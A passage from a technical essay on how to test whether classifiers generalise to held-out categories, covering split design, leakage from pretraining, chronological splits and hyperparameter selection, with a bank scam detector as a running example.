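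Fircă and colleagues prefer clustering because it needs no human labels, gives every object a group, and lowers the correlation almost as much as the supercategory split does while the probes keep more of their performance. The supercategories are also so broad that it is hard to keep a similar share of positive examples in both sets. In extreme cases, every object with an attribute belongs to one supercategory.

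These are good practical reasons, but the higher score alone is not a reason to prefer clustering, because a split can raise scores just by being easier. The researchers tried between 10 and 400 clusters and chose 100 partly because it gave the highest F1 selectivity. The low correlation rules out only one kind of leak, reliance on those 53 groups. It seems best to report both 39.9 and 32.1 as SigLIP's scores at two levels of difficulty.

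Clustering with one model's embeddings might also make the test unfairly hard for that model. Swin-V2, which supplied the embeddings here, lost 8.9 points on the clustering split, while the others lost between 5.0 and 5.7. But Swin-V2 also lost the most on the supercategories, which people had drawn up. In hate-speech detection, *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) found that splits made from one model's internal representations were hard for other models too, and only slightly harder for the model that supplied them. Testers can therefore use one clustering for several models, as long as they don't read much into a small difference between the model that supplied the embeddings and the rest.

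### The same problem in zero-shot learning

Most papers on zero-shot learning compare methods on one standard division of classes into seen and unseen, which Xian and colleagues proposed. In *Generalizability and robustness evaluation of attribute-based zero-shot learning* (2024), Rossi, Fiorentino and colleagues retrained three methods from 2018 to 2021 on other divisions of the same four datasets, which cover animals, birds, flowers and scenes.

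One division used the most typical classes for training and the outliers for testing, based on how far each class's attributes were from those of all the other classes. Compared with the standard division, accuracy on the unseen classes fell by 17 to 26 points in all 12 combinations of method and dataset. The accuracy of one method, CLSWGAN, fell from 68.2% to 50.8% on animals and from 57.0% to 33.8% on birds. When the training and test groups were swapped, CLSWGAN got 52.0% on birds, not far below its result on the standard division, but only 42.2% on animals. The difficulty of a split therefore depends on which group is used for training as well as on the distance between the groups.

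Accuracy also varied between random divisions. On the animal dataset, which has only 10 unseen classes, the standard deviation of CLSWGAN's accuracy was about ten times as large when the unseen classes changed as when only the random starting point of training changed. For another method, it was less than twice as large. Each figure comes from six training runs. Still, a difference of a few points between two methods on a single division is weak evidence that one is better at recognising unseen classes in general.

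### Categories that nobody defined

A tester can only hold out a category after learning what it contains. RVL-CDIP is a widely used collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as "letter", "budget" and "resume". Its makers released it in 2015 and never published definitions of the categories. Larson and Leach (2026) wrote the missing definitions in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. They read 1,000 training pages from each category, then revised their definitions over about two years while a team of volunteers checked every label in the collection.

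The "resume" category turned out to include scanned business cards, and "budget" included receipts. Gu and colleagues (2023) had used receipts as examples of documents from outside the 16 categories, and Sheikh and colleagues (2025) had used business cards in the same way. In a test of whether a classifier notices unfamiliar documents, one that confidently labels a business card "resume" will be marked wrong, even though it learned that label from its training data. Larson and Leach point out that both teams had no published definitions to check. The audit did not rerun the two studies, so the effect on their results is unknown.

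Gu and colleagues also held out "letter" while leaving "memo" in the training data. By the audit's definitions, about 13% of the pages labelled "letter" are memos, a type the model had already seen. Borderline cases like these require a decision about two categories at once. Cheques, for example, appeared in both "budget" and "invoice", and Larson and Leach assigned them to "budget" because cheques made up 8.8% of the pages reviewed there but only 3.8% of those in "invoice".

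A new category can also be confused with a new source. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (2022), Larson and other colleagues had built a separate test set for each. One contains documents from new sources that belong to the 16 familiar categories, and the other contains documents that fit none of them. In the later audit, classifiers that used only the page image lost up to 28 points of accuracy on familiar categories from new sources. A test that changes category and source together could show a drop of that size even if the new categories caused no difficulty.

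### Measuring the distance to the training data

Even when categories are carefully defined, the examples in a held-out category can closely resemble the training data. Biologists sort proteins into families and group the families into superfamilies. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets*, examined a benchmark that holds out whole families, and found that 97% of the test proteins still had a similar protein in the training set. When the benchmark held out superfamilies, 71% of the test proteins did, and the accuracy of two neural networks was 50% lower than on the family split.

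Their method, Spectra, uses a series of splits instead of a single one. It compares all pairs of examples, builds splits with less and less overlap between training and test sets, and retrains the model on each. This gives a curve of score against overlap. Ektefaie and colleagues also summarise the curve by the area under it, but this area can be high even when the score falls sharply. A simple model that predicted whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the drug rifampicin had an area of 0.86, although its AUROC fell from above 0.9 to 0.5 as the overlap shrank.

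Anyone who reports overlap needs to define it. Ektefaie and colleagues define it as the share of test examples that have a similar training example. *Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories* (2025), which applies Spectra to patient data, defines it as the share of training examples that have a similar test example. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and 10 test examples, and each test example is similar to exactly one training example, a different one in each case. The overlap is 100% by the first definition and 1% by the second.

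Raw distances between embeddings are hard to interpret, so it helps to put them on a scale. Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Watch and Learn*, did this for a set of training images from five sources. For each source, they measured the distance d from its average embedding to that of a test set. The floor was the distance to other images from the same source, and the ceiling was the distance to unrelated photographs. In symbols:

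calibrated distance = (d − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Most of Shabtay and colleagues' test sets were 70% to 170% away from the nearest training source. They excluded two tests that used computer-generated scenes of simple objects, because these were only 8% away and 93% of their images were nearly identical to some training image.

An embedding distance covers only what the embedding captures. In this case that was mainly how the images looked, yet both the training data and the tests included arithmetic on numbers shown in pictures. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *The Generalization Spectrum*. They trained a language model on 64 programming problems and tested it at increasing distances from them: the same problem in another programming language, the same computation with a new story around it, a different problem that needs the same type of algorithm, and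 an unrelated problem. The average text similarity to the original was 0.373 for problems with the same type of algorithm and 0.346 for unrelated ones, so text similarity alone would hardly have separated the two groups. The overlap in algorithm labels was 100% for the first group and 17% for the second.

The ranking of training methods changed with distance in this experiment too. Showing the model the solved original as an example gave a 63% success rate on the same computation with a new story, compared with 43% for a model trained by reinforcement learning. On different problems with the same type of algorithm, the rates were 17% and 32%. (The more distant problems were also somewhat harder, which by itself can lower a score.)

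### A procedure

These studies suggest four steps for a tester who wants to claim that a classifier works on unseen categories:

1. Write a definition of every category, including the training categories, and check it against a sample of the examples. Decide where borderline cases go before running the test.
2. Measure the distance from each held-out category to its nearest training category, on a scale with a floor and a ceiling. If possible, use a second measure that does not depend on embeddings, such as shared labels.
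3. Hold out categories at two or more levels of coarseness, with training sets of the same size, so that a smaller training set cannot explain a lower score.
4. Report each score next to its distance and name the nearest training category.

For the bank's scam detector, the report might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Held out of training | Nearest training category | Calibrated distance | Accuracy |
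|---|---|---|---|
| Fake customs charges, a subtype of parcel notice | Other parcel notices | 10% | 95% |
| Prize draws | Security alerts | 50% | 80% |
| Parcel notices, prize draws and security alerts | Pleas from a supposed relative | 85% | 60% |

When fake job offers start to arrive, the engineers can measure how far the offers are from the training data before anyone has labelled enough for a test. If the distance is 65%, the table suggests an accuracy between 60% and 80%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only three points, but it is more useful than the 97% from the random split.

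The last row also shows the danger of holding out too much. The detector in that row trained only on pleas from supposed relatives. If none of those messages contained a link, the detector could not learn that a link to a fake website is a sign of a scam. Its 60% might then reflect a gap in the training data that a better learning method could not fix. Rossi and colleagues make the same point with a zebra described as a horse with stripes. If no animal in the training data has stripes, no method can learn to recognise a zebra from that description.

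Keeping as many attributes as possible in training does not reliably solve the problem. When Rossi and colleagues put the classes with the most attributes into the training set, accuracy was lower than on the standard division in 11 of 12 combinations of method and dataset. A more direct check is to list the cues a person would use to recognise the concept and confirm that each one appears in the remaining training categories. If a cue is missing, the tester can hold out a smaller group, or keep the coarse test and report the missing cue.

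## Choosing how to hold categories out

After defining the categories, the tester has to decide which ones to remove, how many to remove at a time, and how many models to train. Each choice supports a different claim. A bank that wants to know how its detector will handle next year's scams needs a different split from a bank that wants to use its detector on messages another bank collected.

### Grouped cross-validation and leave-one-category-out

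In grouped cross-validation, the tester tags every example with a group and splits the data so that no group is in both the training and test sets. With 20 groups and five folds, the tester trains five models, each on 16 groups, and tests each model on the other four. The groups can be categories, sources, patients or anything else that might make examples resemble one another, and the choice of group determines what the test can show. *Ampe-DB* (2026), a dataset of people playing a Ghanaian game, uses participants as groups. A model that passes this test can recognise familiar movements when one of the players is new, but it might still fail on a new movement. For the four-movement task, *Ampe-DB* could hold out only 6 of the 15 participants, because the others lacked recordings of at least one movement.

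Leave-one-category-out is grouped cross-validation with a single category in each fold. For k categories, the algorithm is:

1. Pick a category g and remove all its examples, both positive and negative.
2. From each of the other k − 1 categories, set some examples aside as an in-distribution test set.
3. Train a new model on the remaining examples, without using g for any tuning.
4. Measure the model's accuracy on the in-distribution test set and on g.
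5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until every category has had its turn as g.
6. Report all k held-out accuracies, their average, and the category gap.

In symbols, if f₋g is the model trained without category g,

held-out-category accuracy = (1/k) Σ_g A(g; f₋g)

This takes k training runs, which require little compute for a probe but a lot for a large language model. The average describes the training method, because each of the k accuracies comes from a different model. The bank would normally train its final detector on all k categories, which leaves no unseen category to test it on. Training on one more category often helps the final detector, but it can also hurt, as it did for one injection dataset in Fomin's study.

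Examples from a held-out category can also differ from the training data in other ways. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) tests whether a classifier of brain recordings can detect a type of epileptic seizure that it was not trained on, holding out four types in turn. Many patients have more than one type, so some recordings of the held-out type come from patients in the training data and others come from new patients. A classifier could reject the latter just because the patient is new. The study therefore uses new patients for its main score and reports familiar patients separately as a control. If the classifier rejected far fewer recordings from familiar patients, much of the main score would be due to the patients being new rather than the seizure type.

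Leave-one-source-out holds out one whole dataset at a time, so it needs one training run per dataset. It supports the claim that a detector works on data someone else has collected, but not that it works on unseen categories, because the training datasets may contain some of the same categories as the held-out dataset.

### A worked example

Paudel and Stringhini (2025) used leave-one-category-out to test *LOKI*, a system that looks for scam websites before victims report them. LOKI predicts which search queries will bring up the most scams by estimating each query's toxicity, the share of returned websites that a separate classifier labels as scams. For instance, "Double my bitcoin quickly" returned 6 scam sites out of 20, a toxicity of 0.3, while "safe ways to buy bitcoins" returned 2, a toxicity of 0.1.

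LOKI predicts from the query text alone, because running more than a million searches would cost too much. During training, it is also trained to imitate a teacher model that has access to the search results. In each of five folds, Paudel and Stringhini trained on four scam categories and tested on the fifth. The table gives the average toxicity of the queries that each method selected.

| Held-out category | Best simple rule | DistilBERT | LOKI | Teacher | Highest possible |
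|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and fashion | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Cryptocurrency and money | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Dating and gambling | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Medical and pharmacy | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Pets and animals | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The simple rules select queries by features such as price words or low competition among advertisers. DistilBERT is a small language model trained on the same queries without a teacher. The last column is the average for the 20 queries that turned out to be the most toxic.

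On cryptocurrency queries, LOKI reached 87% of the highest possible toxicity without having trained on that category. On shopping queries, also held out of training, it reached only 63% and did no better than a simple rule. The average across categories does not show this weak result. Holding out cryptocurrency removed more queries than holding out shopping did, so a smaller training set does not explain the difference.

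The simple rules are a stronger baseline than they look because the table gives the rule that worked best for each category, and some of these rules used words from that category's own queries. Rules built from one category's words often did worse on another. For example, rules using words from dating and gambling queries found medical queries with a toxicity of 0.14, compared with 0.23 for words from medical queries.

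The table would be more informative with a column for a LOKI model that had also trained on the held-out category, because the difference between the two models' scores would be the category gap. The scores may also be slightly too high, since Paudel and Stringhini chose the final version of the teacher using 10% of the held-out category's queries.

### Fixed blocks and task families

When training takes a lot of compute, the tester can hold one block of categories out of training and test every model on it. Research on instruction tuning (fine-tuning a language model on many tasks phrased as written instructions) shows how much training this saves.

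*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) sorts 62 datasets into 12 clusters of similar tasks, such as translation or natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). It counts a task as unseen only if the whole cluster was absent from training, whereas some earlier researchers required only that the same dataset be absent. Wei and colleagues trained a separate model for each cluster they tested. They also left out closely related clusters, such as paraphrase tasks when testing on inference. Each training run of their model, FLAN, took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores, so testing ten clusters this way would take about 25 days on the same hardware.

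Instruction tuning improved the two largest models (68 and 137 billion parameters) on tasks from the held-out clusters, but made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse on them. Testing only on the training tasks could have hidden this problem.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) instead held out a fixed block of four of its 12 tasks and trained one main model, T0, on datasets from the rest. The block included sentence completion as well as inference because the two might be too similar to separate. T0 matched or beat the much larger GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets in the block. This comparison needed only one training run, but the result depends on a single choice of four tasks.

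In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly used a fixed block of held-out categories to test agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over several steps. The categories are task families or environments (programs that each generate one type of task and check the answers). *RLVE* (2025) kept 50 environments out of training and used them to compare models trained on 1, 4, 16 and 256 others. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) excluded 30 of its 200 environments, chosen at random, from every training run.

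Choosing the held-out categories at random prevents the tester from picking convenient ones, but it can leave closely related categories in training. The tester can instead choose them deliberately. *ActivityNarrated* (2026), a study of body-worn motion sensors, held out walking, sitting and jumping because they cover three different sorts of movement. Its test data for these activities came from a person who was also absent from training.

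Several of these studies report results for both seen and unseen categories. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained agents on four types of household task in a text-based simulation and held out two, cooling an object and picking up two objects. Ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) raised the success rate by more than 20 points on three of the four training types. On the held-out types, the rate rose by about 15 points, from 42.8% to 58.1% for cooling and from 21.2% to 36.0% for picking up two objects. However, the held-out types were similar to the training types, which included heating an object and picking up one object.

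The difference can be much larger. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) trained an agent on variants of 20 task families and tested it on 199 tasks, 179 of them from other families. The share of tasks solved on a single attempt rose from 51.5% to 65.2% overall, and from 54.3% to 62.9% on those 179. If every task counts equally, these figures imply a rise from about 26% to 86% on the 20 tasks from the training families, which is about seven times the gain on the unseen families.

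Training can make an agent worse on unseen families. In preliminary experiments for *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), scores on held-out environments fell during reinforcement learning while scores on the training domains rose. A tester who measures both at several points in training can see when the held-out scores start to fall.

"Unseen" should be defined as carefully for agents as for classifiers. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes new tasks in a familiar environment from new environments, where the background knowledge, the information the agent receives and the actions it can take may all differ.

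### Inputs with two parts

Some models take a pair of inputs, such as a drug and a protein, and either one can be new. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, showed how this misled biologists predicting which proteins interact. They divided test pairs by whether both proteins, one or neither had appeared in the training data, and found that seven prediction methods performed significantly differently on these three classes.

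In random splits of the standard datasets, both proteins were familiar in more than 99% of test pairs. Among all possible pairs of human proteins, only 19.2% had two proteins that appeared in well-established interactions, while 49.2% had one and 31.6% had none. If a fraction p of proteins is familiar, simple probability predicts that p² of pairs have two familiar proteins, 2p(1 − p) have one and (1 − p)² have none. With p = 0.44, these shares are 19%, 49% and 31%.

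*Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* reports results for a later method on Park and Marcotte's yeast data. The method's AUROC was 0.82 both in ordinary cross-validation and on pairs where both proteins appeared in the training data. It fell to 0.62 when only one protein did and 0.61 when neither did, so a single new protein caused nearly all of the drop.

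To run a double hold-out, the tester sets aside some of the parts and trains only on pairs that contain none of them. If 20% of the parts are set aside and every possible pair is in the data, 64% of pairs remain for training, 32% have one new part and 4% have two. This makes the training set smaller and leaves a very small test set for the hardest case, pairs with two new parts. When the two parts are different kinds of thing, such as a drug and a protein, there are four cases, and Park and Marcotte recommend a separate score for each.

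The same method can separate the effect of new categories from the effect of new sources. The bank could report four accuracies, one for each combination of familiar or new kinds of scam and familiar or new archives.

### Holding out the negatives too

If the bank holds out fake job offers but tests the detector on them alongside genuine parcel notices like those in training, the detector can do well by recognising the parcel notices.

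Suppose a detector has learned what honest messages on its four training topics look like, and flags nearly everything else as a scam. The first two rows of this invented table show this detector's results on two test sets. The third row shows results for a detector whose training also included honest messages from recruiters. Each test set has 100 fake job offers and 100 honest messages.

| Honest messages in training | Honest messages in the test | Fake job offers flagged | Honest messages flagged | Accuracy |
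|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four familiar topics | Four familiar topics | 90 | 3 | 93.5% |
| Four familiar topics | Recruitment | 90 | 85 | 52.5% |
| Four familiar topics and recruitment | Recruitment | 10 | 2 | 54% |

The 93.5% accuracy is weak evidence that the detector has learned what a scam is, because accuracy falls almost to chance when the test includes honest recruiters. The detector can't distinguish real job offers from fake ones. In the third row, the detector was trained on many honest messages about jobs and no fraudulent ones, so it learned to classify messages about jobs as honest. To test whether a detector has learned the concept, the tester should use the design in the second row, which keeps both fake and real job offers out of training. The third design is still worth running if the bank already has honest recruiter messages on file, because the real detector would then train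 on them.

When a category has no natural matching negatives, the tester can hold out a separate source of negatives and report the model's false-positive rate on it. The Enron dataset in Fomin's study contains only harmless emails, so the probe's drop in accuracy when this dataset was held out came entirely from a rise in false positives.

Tests of open-set recognition need examples from known categories as well as unknown ones, because a classifier that rejects every input would score perfectly on unknown categories alone. *Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation* (2026) therefore mixes traffic from the held-out internet service with traffic from known services.

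### Splitting by date

In a chronological split, the tester trains on everything up to a cut-off date and tests on what came later. This imitates real use most closely and takes one training run for each cut-off date.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, applied this approach to detectors of malicious Android apps. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split usually puts at least one member of every family in the training set. In real use, new families keep appearing. *TESSERACT* used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, to test two published detectors. The table gives their F1 scores.

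| Split | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Tested on apps older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The third row is another case of mismatched negatives. If the malicious apps are older than the harmless ones, a detector can separate them by features that reveal an app's age, such as calls to functions that Android introduced later. MaMaDroid's score was about twice as high under this faulty design as under the realistic one.

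The drop in the last row comes from changes in old families over time as well as from new families. To make a claim about unseen categories, the tester has to label each later example by whether its family was in the training data, and score the two groups separately. The extended *TESSERACT* (2024) found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even when they are retrained on newer data.

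Detectors of machine-written text face a similar problem whenever a company releases a new language model. David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained a detector on the output of one OpenAI model at a time and tested it on four. The table gives the share of machine-written texts the detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, averaged over ten training runs.

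| Detector trained on | GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | o4-mini (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

The detector trained on GPT-3.5 still worked on the next model in the table but caught only 22% of texts from o4-mini. A lack of data does not explain this, because the GPT-3.5 detector had about five times as many training examples as the o4-mini detector, which caught 56% of GPT-3.5 texts. A tester who ignored the dates and held out GPT-3.5 would therefore overestimate how well detectors work on future models.

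Training on an older model and testing on a newer one is not always harder than the reverse, though. Among Anthropic's models, a detector trained on Claude 3 Opus, the oldest of the four David used, caught 58% of texts from Claude 4 Sonnet, the newest, while a detector trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught 48% of texts from Claude 3 Opus. The human texts came from the same collections in training and testing, so these results measure performance on text from new models, not on new kinds of human writing. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) also note in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* that detectors with high accuracy on familiar data often perform poorly when the way the text was generated changes.

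### Matching the protocol to the claim

The table lists the least demanding protocol that supports each claim. Wherever it mentions held-out categories, their matched negatives should be held out too.

| Intended claim | Protocol | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| The detector works on new examples of familiar categories | Random split | One |
| The training method works on familiar categories from a new source | Leave-one-source-out | One per source |
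| The training method works on a category it has not seen | Leave-one-category-out | One per category |
| The same claim, with too many categories to hold out singly | Grouped cross-validation with several categories per fold | One per fold |
| The training method works on a new category from new people or sources | Leave-one-category-out, with separate scores for familiar and new people or sources | One per category |
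| One agent or training method beats another on unseen task families | Fixed block of held-out families | One per agent or method |
| The model works on pairs in which one or both parts are new | Double hold-out, with a separate score for each case | One |
| A detector trained today will work on categories that appear later | Chronological split, with separate scores for old and new categories | One per cut-off date |

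## Keeping the held-out categories out of training and tuning

All of these protocols assume that the held-out category plays no part in building the classifier. Removing every labelled example of the category does not guarantee this. The model may already have been trained on examples of it during pretraining, when the model learns from a large general collection before the tester trains it further. The tester may also have used the category, perhaps without noticing, to choose settings, a threshold or the wording of a prompt. Such leaks tend to raise the held-out score, which makes the category gap look smaller than it is.

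### Classes that the feature extractor had already seen

The best-documented leak comes from zero-shot learning. Researchers often used a network pretrained on 1,000 ImageNet classes to extract features from their photographs, then trained on those features. Xian and colleagues compared the 1,000 classes with the test classes of four common benchmarks and found overlaps in all four. In AWA1, Lampert and colleagues' animal dataset, the supposedly unseen animals included chimpanzees, leopards and hippopotamuses, but the network had trained on labelled photographs of all three.

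Xian and colleagues drew up corrected splits with no overlapping test classes. In the extended version of the study, they ran 13 methods on both the old and the corrected splits. The corrected splits are the standard ones that Rossi and colleagues later varied.

| Benchmark | Test classes found in ImageNet | Average change in accuracy after correction | Range across methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| aPY (objects and animals) | 7 of 12 | +0.6 points | −15.8 to +14.2 |
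| AWA1 (animals) | 6 of 10 | −16.5 points | −27.6 to −8.7 |
| SUN (scenes) | 6 of 72 | −1.9 points | −5.4 to +2.0 |
| CUB (birds) | 1 of 50 | −0.8 points | −3.7 to +2.5 |

After the correction, every method lost accuracy on AWA1, and one fell from 80.6% to 53.0%. But on aPY, where almost as large a share of the classes had leaked, nine of the 13 methods improved. The corrected splits test different classes, which may be easier or harder, so the change in accuracy reflects both the removal of the leak and any difference in difficulty. On the old splits, all the methods were more accurate on the overlapping test classes than on the others, which is more direct evidence of a leak. The correction also changed the ranking, and one method, SYNC, dropped from second place to seventh.

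Gowda, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2021), in *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition*, found the same leak in video and ran a control that separates the two effects. Most systems for recognising actions used a network pretrained on Kinetics-400, a collection of labelled videos. Its classes covered 70 of the 101 actions in the UCF101 benchmark, 29 of the 51 in HMDB51, and 13 of the 16 in a third benchmark. Gowda and colleagues dropped the third because of this overlap. For the other two, they built a split called TruZe, in which no test class overlaps with Kinetics, and compared it with ten random splits of the same size. Six methods scored between 1.1 and 6.8 points lower on TruZe than on the random splits for UCF101, and between 1.7 and 8.9 points lower for HMDB51.

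The control experiment replaced the pretrained features with hand-designed measurements of motion, which need no pretraining. The difference in results between the random splits and TruZe almost vanished, so the TruZe classes were not much harder in themselves. The method whose performance dropped least on both benchmarks was the only one whose developers had removed the overlapping classes from its pretraining data.

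Comparing class names would have missed some of the overlap, such as "typing" in UCF101, which is "using computer" in Kinetics. Gowda and colleagues therefore ran the pretrained network on the test videos to see which of its own labels it predicted, measured the similarity of the class names with sentence embeddings, and checked the matches by hand. They kept "pizza tossing" as an unseen class because nobody tosses a pizza in the Kinetics videos of "making pizza".

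### Models pretrained on the web

When the pretraining data come from the whole web, a tester cannot set aside the overlapping classes and must instead ask how much exposure the model has had. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets occur in five large collections of captioned images. They searched the captions for each concept, used a tagging model to search the images, and counted only the pairs in which both the caption and the image matched. Counting from captions alone would have been inaccurate, because in 5% to 36% of pairs the caption and the image shared no concept.

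They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, including ten versions of CLIP. For CLIP, the relationship was roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of pretraining examples)

If accuracy rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in examples of a concept, going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 adds 10 points, and the next 10 points take another 90,000 examples. On a new test set of 290 rare concepts, such as "wormsnake", CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise, which would exaggerate the effect of frequency. However, the trend also appeared in models trained entirely on computer-generated images with a different mix of concepts.

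Deleting near-copies of the test images from the pretraining data does not remove the model's exposure to that type of image. When Udandarao and colleagues deleted the 50 million most similar images, performance dropped but the trend remained. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) explains that other images of the same type are still in the data. Earlier researchers had tested CLIP on sketches and paintings as an unfamiliar style. Such pictures made up at least 7.9% of a typical pretraining set of 200 million images, and at least 6.4% after a previous study had pruned the near-copies. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, it did noticeably worse on sketches and paintings.

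Some researchers conclude that a model trained on web-scale data has already seen every ordinary category. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that such models have probably seen most of the image styles in existing benchmarks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that using a pretrained model brings its entire pretraining set into the experiment. By this standard, a bank that builds its scam detector on a large language model cannot hold out prize-draw scams, because the web is full of fake prize draws and articles warning about them.

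The opposing position is that "unseen in labelled training" is a useful claim as long as the tester states it in those words. The bank will use a pretrained model, so a test without one would measure a detector that nobody plans to run. The bank wants to know whether labels for some kinds of scam are enough to catch a kind it has no labels for.

The second position seems right for most detectors, provided the held-out category is about as familiar to the pretrained model as the categories that will appear later. Prize-draw scams are decades old, so the pretraining data probably include them, but the data won't include a scam invented next year. A test on prize draws may therefore overestimate how well the detector will catch next year's scam. The bank should also hold out a category that first appeared after the model's pretraining data were collected.

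In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how much this familiarity matters. Before fine-tuning, they recorded how closely CLIP's embedding of each test image matched its embedding of the correct label. They then fine-tuned the model on some image styles, tested it on others, and scored the well-matched and poorly matched images separately.

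| Training | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, the best single specialised method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning that included the test styles | 91.0% | 75.8% |

The last row is an upper limit, and it also falls by 15 points, so some of the poorly matched images are harder. CLIPood falls by almost 28 points, a drop that its average over all the images, 78.1%, does not show.

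A quick check is to score the pretrained model on the held-out data before training it further. In the same study, CLIP without any fine-tuning got 97.0% on held-out styles in the PACS dataset. CLIPood got 96.8%, so its high score doesn't show that it learned much from the other styles. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced CLIP's accuracy to 85.2%. PACS is now of little use for measuring what models learn from labelled examples. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a simple linear classifier on a large CLIP model's features reached 98.6%, equal to the best published result.

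*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggests another warning sign: retraining only a network's last layer gives a higher held-out score than fine-tuning the whole network. Retraining only the last layer relies more on pretraining, so if it scores higher, much of that score probably comes from pretraining. With a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, retraining only the last layer scored slightly higher on held-out photographs in PACS (97.7% against 97.4%) and much lower on held-out sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). The sign is not proof, since fine-tuning can also damage good features.

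Yu and colleagues recommend networks pretrained on images without labels, which removed this warning sign in their tests. But among fine-tuned networks of the same size, the best one pretrained without labels scored 57.3% on a dataset of household and office objects, compared with 65.5% for one pretrained with labels. Networks pretrained without labels are better suited to comparing training methods than to predicting how a bank's detector will perform.

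### Choosing settings without the held-out category

Every training method has settings that someone must choose, such as the learning rate or the number of training steps. If the tester tries 20 settings and keeps the one that scores best on the held-out category, the tester has used that category for tuning. This happened to some extent with LOKI's teacher model and with the choice of layer for Fomin's probes.

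Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that many papers did not explain how their authors had chosen the settings. They built DomainBed, a common testbed, and used it to compare nine training methods under three selection rules. DomainBed holds out domains, which are styles or sources of data such as sketches or photographs from one camera, but the rules apply equally to categories:

1. Set aside some examples from every training domain and choose the settings that do best on them.
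2. Leave out each training domain in turn, train on the others, and choose the settings with the best average on the domains left out. Then retrain on all the training domains.
3. Choose the settings that do best on examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept this as a valid benchmark. They included it for comparison and allowed each method only 20 looks at the test domain.

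The experiment involved training 45,900 networks. The table shows average accuracy over seven datasets for two methods. Plain training pools the training domains and minimises the average error. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every domain.

| Selection rule | Plain training | IRM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from the training domains | 67.0% (3rd of 9) | 66.0% (8th) | CORAL, 67.2% |
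| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% (4th) | 62.9% (6th) | MMD, 64.7% |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9% (6th) | 69.2% (2nd) | MMD, 69.4% |

On average, IRM beat plain training when both were tuned on the test domain, but did worse under either of the other rules. Nearly all of IRM's rise comes from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. IRM's accuracy on it rose from 51.8% under the first rule to 70.2% under the third. On the other six datasets, IRM was 1.8 points behind plain training even when both were tuned on the test domain. No method beat plain training by more than one point on average under any of the rules.

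### What later comparisons found

Several recent comparisons agree with DomainBed. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), no specialised training objective was significantly better than plain training, and some were significantly worse. *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification* (2026) reports that two specialised methods did not seem to outperform plain training. A method tested in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) averaged 1.6 points below plain training over four datasets, though the difference was not significant after adjustment.

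*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed evidence from 7,402 networks trained on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals. It describes the gains over plain training as marginal. That fits the sentiment task, where the best method scored 66.6% and plain training 65.6%, but not the diagnosis of motor faults, where the scores were 78.2% and 69.9%. The stronger finding is that no method was consistently best, since one that led on several sets of kitchen videos came last on the motors.

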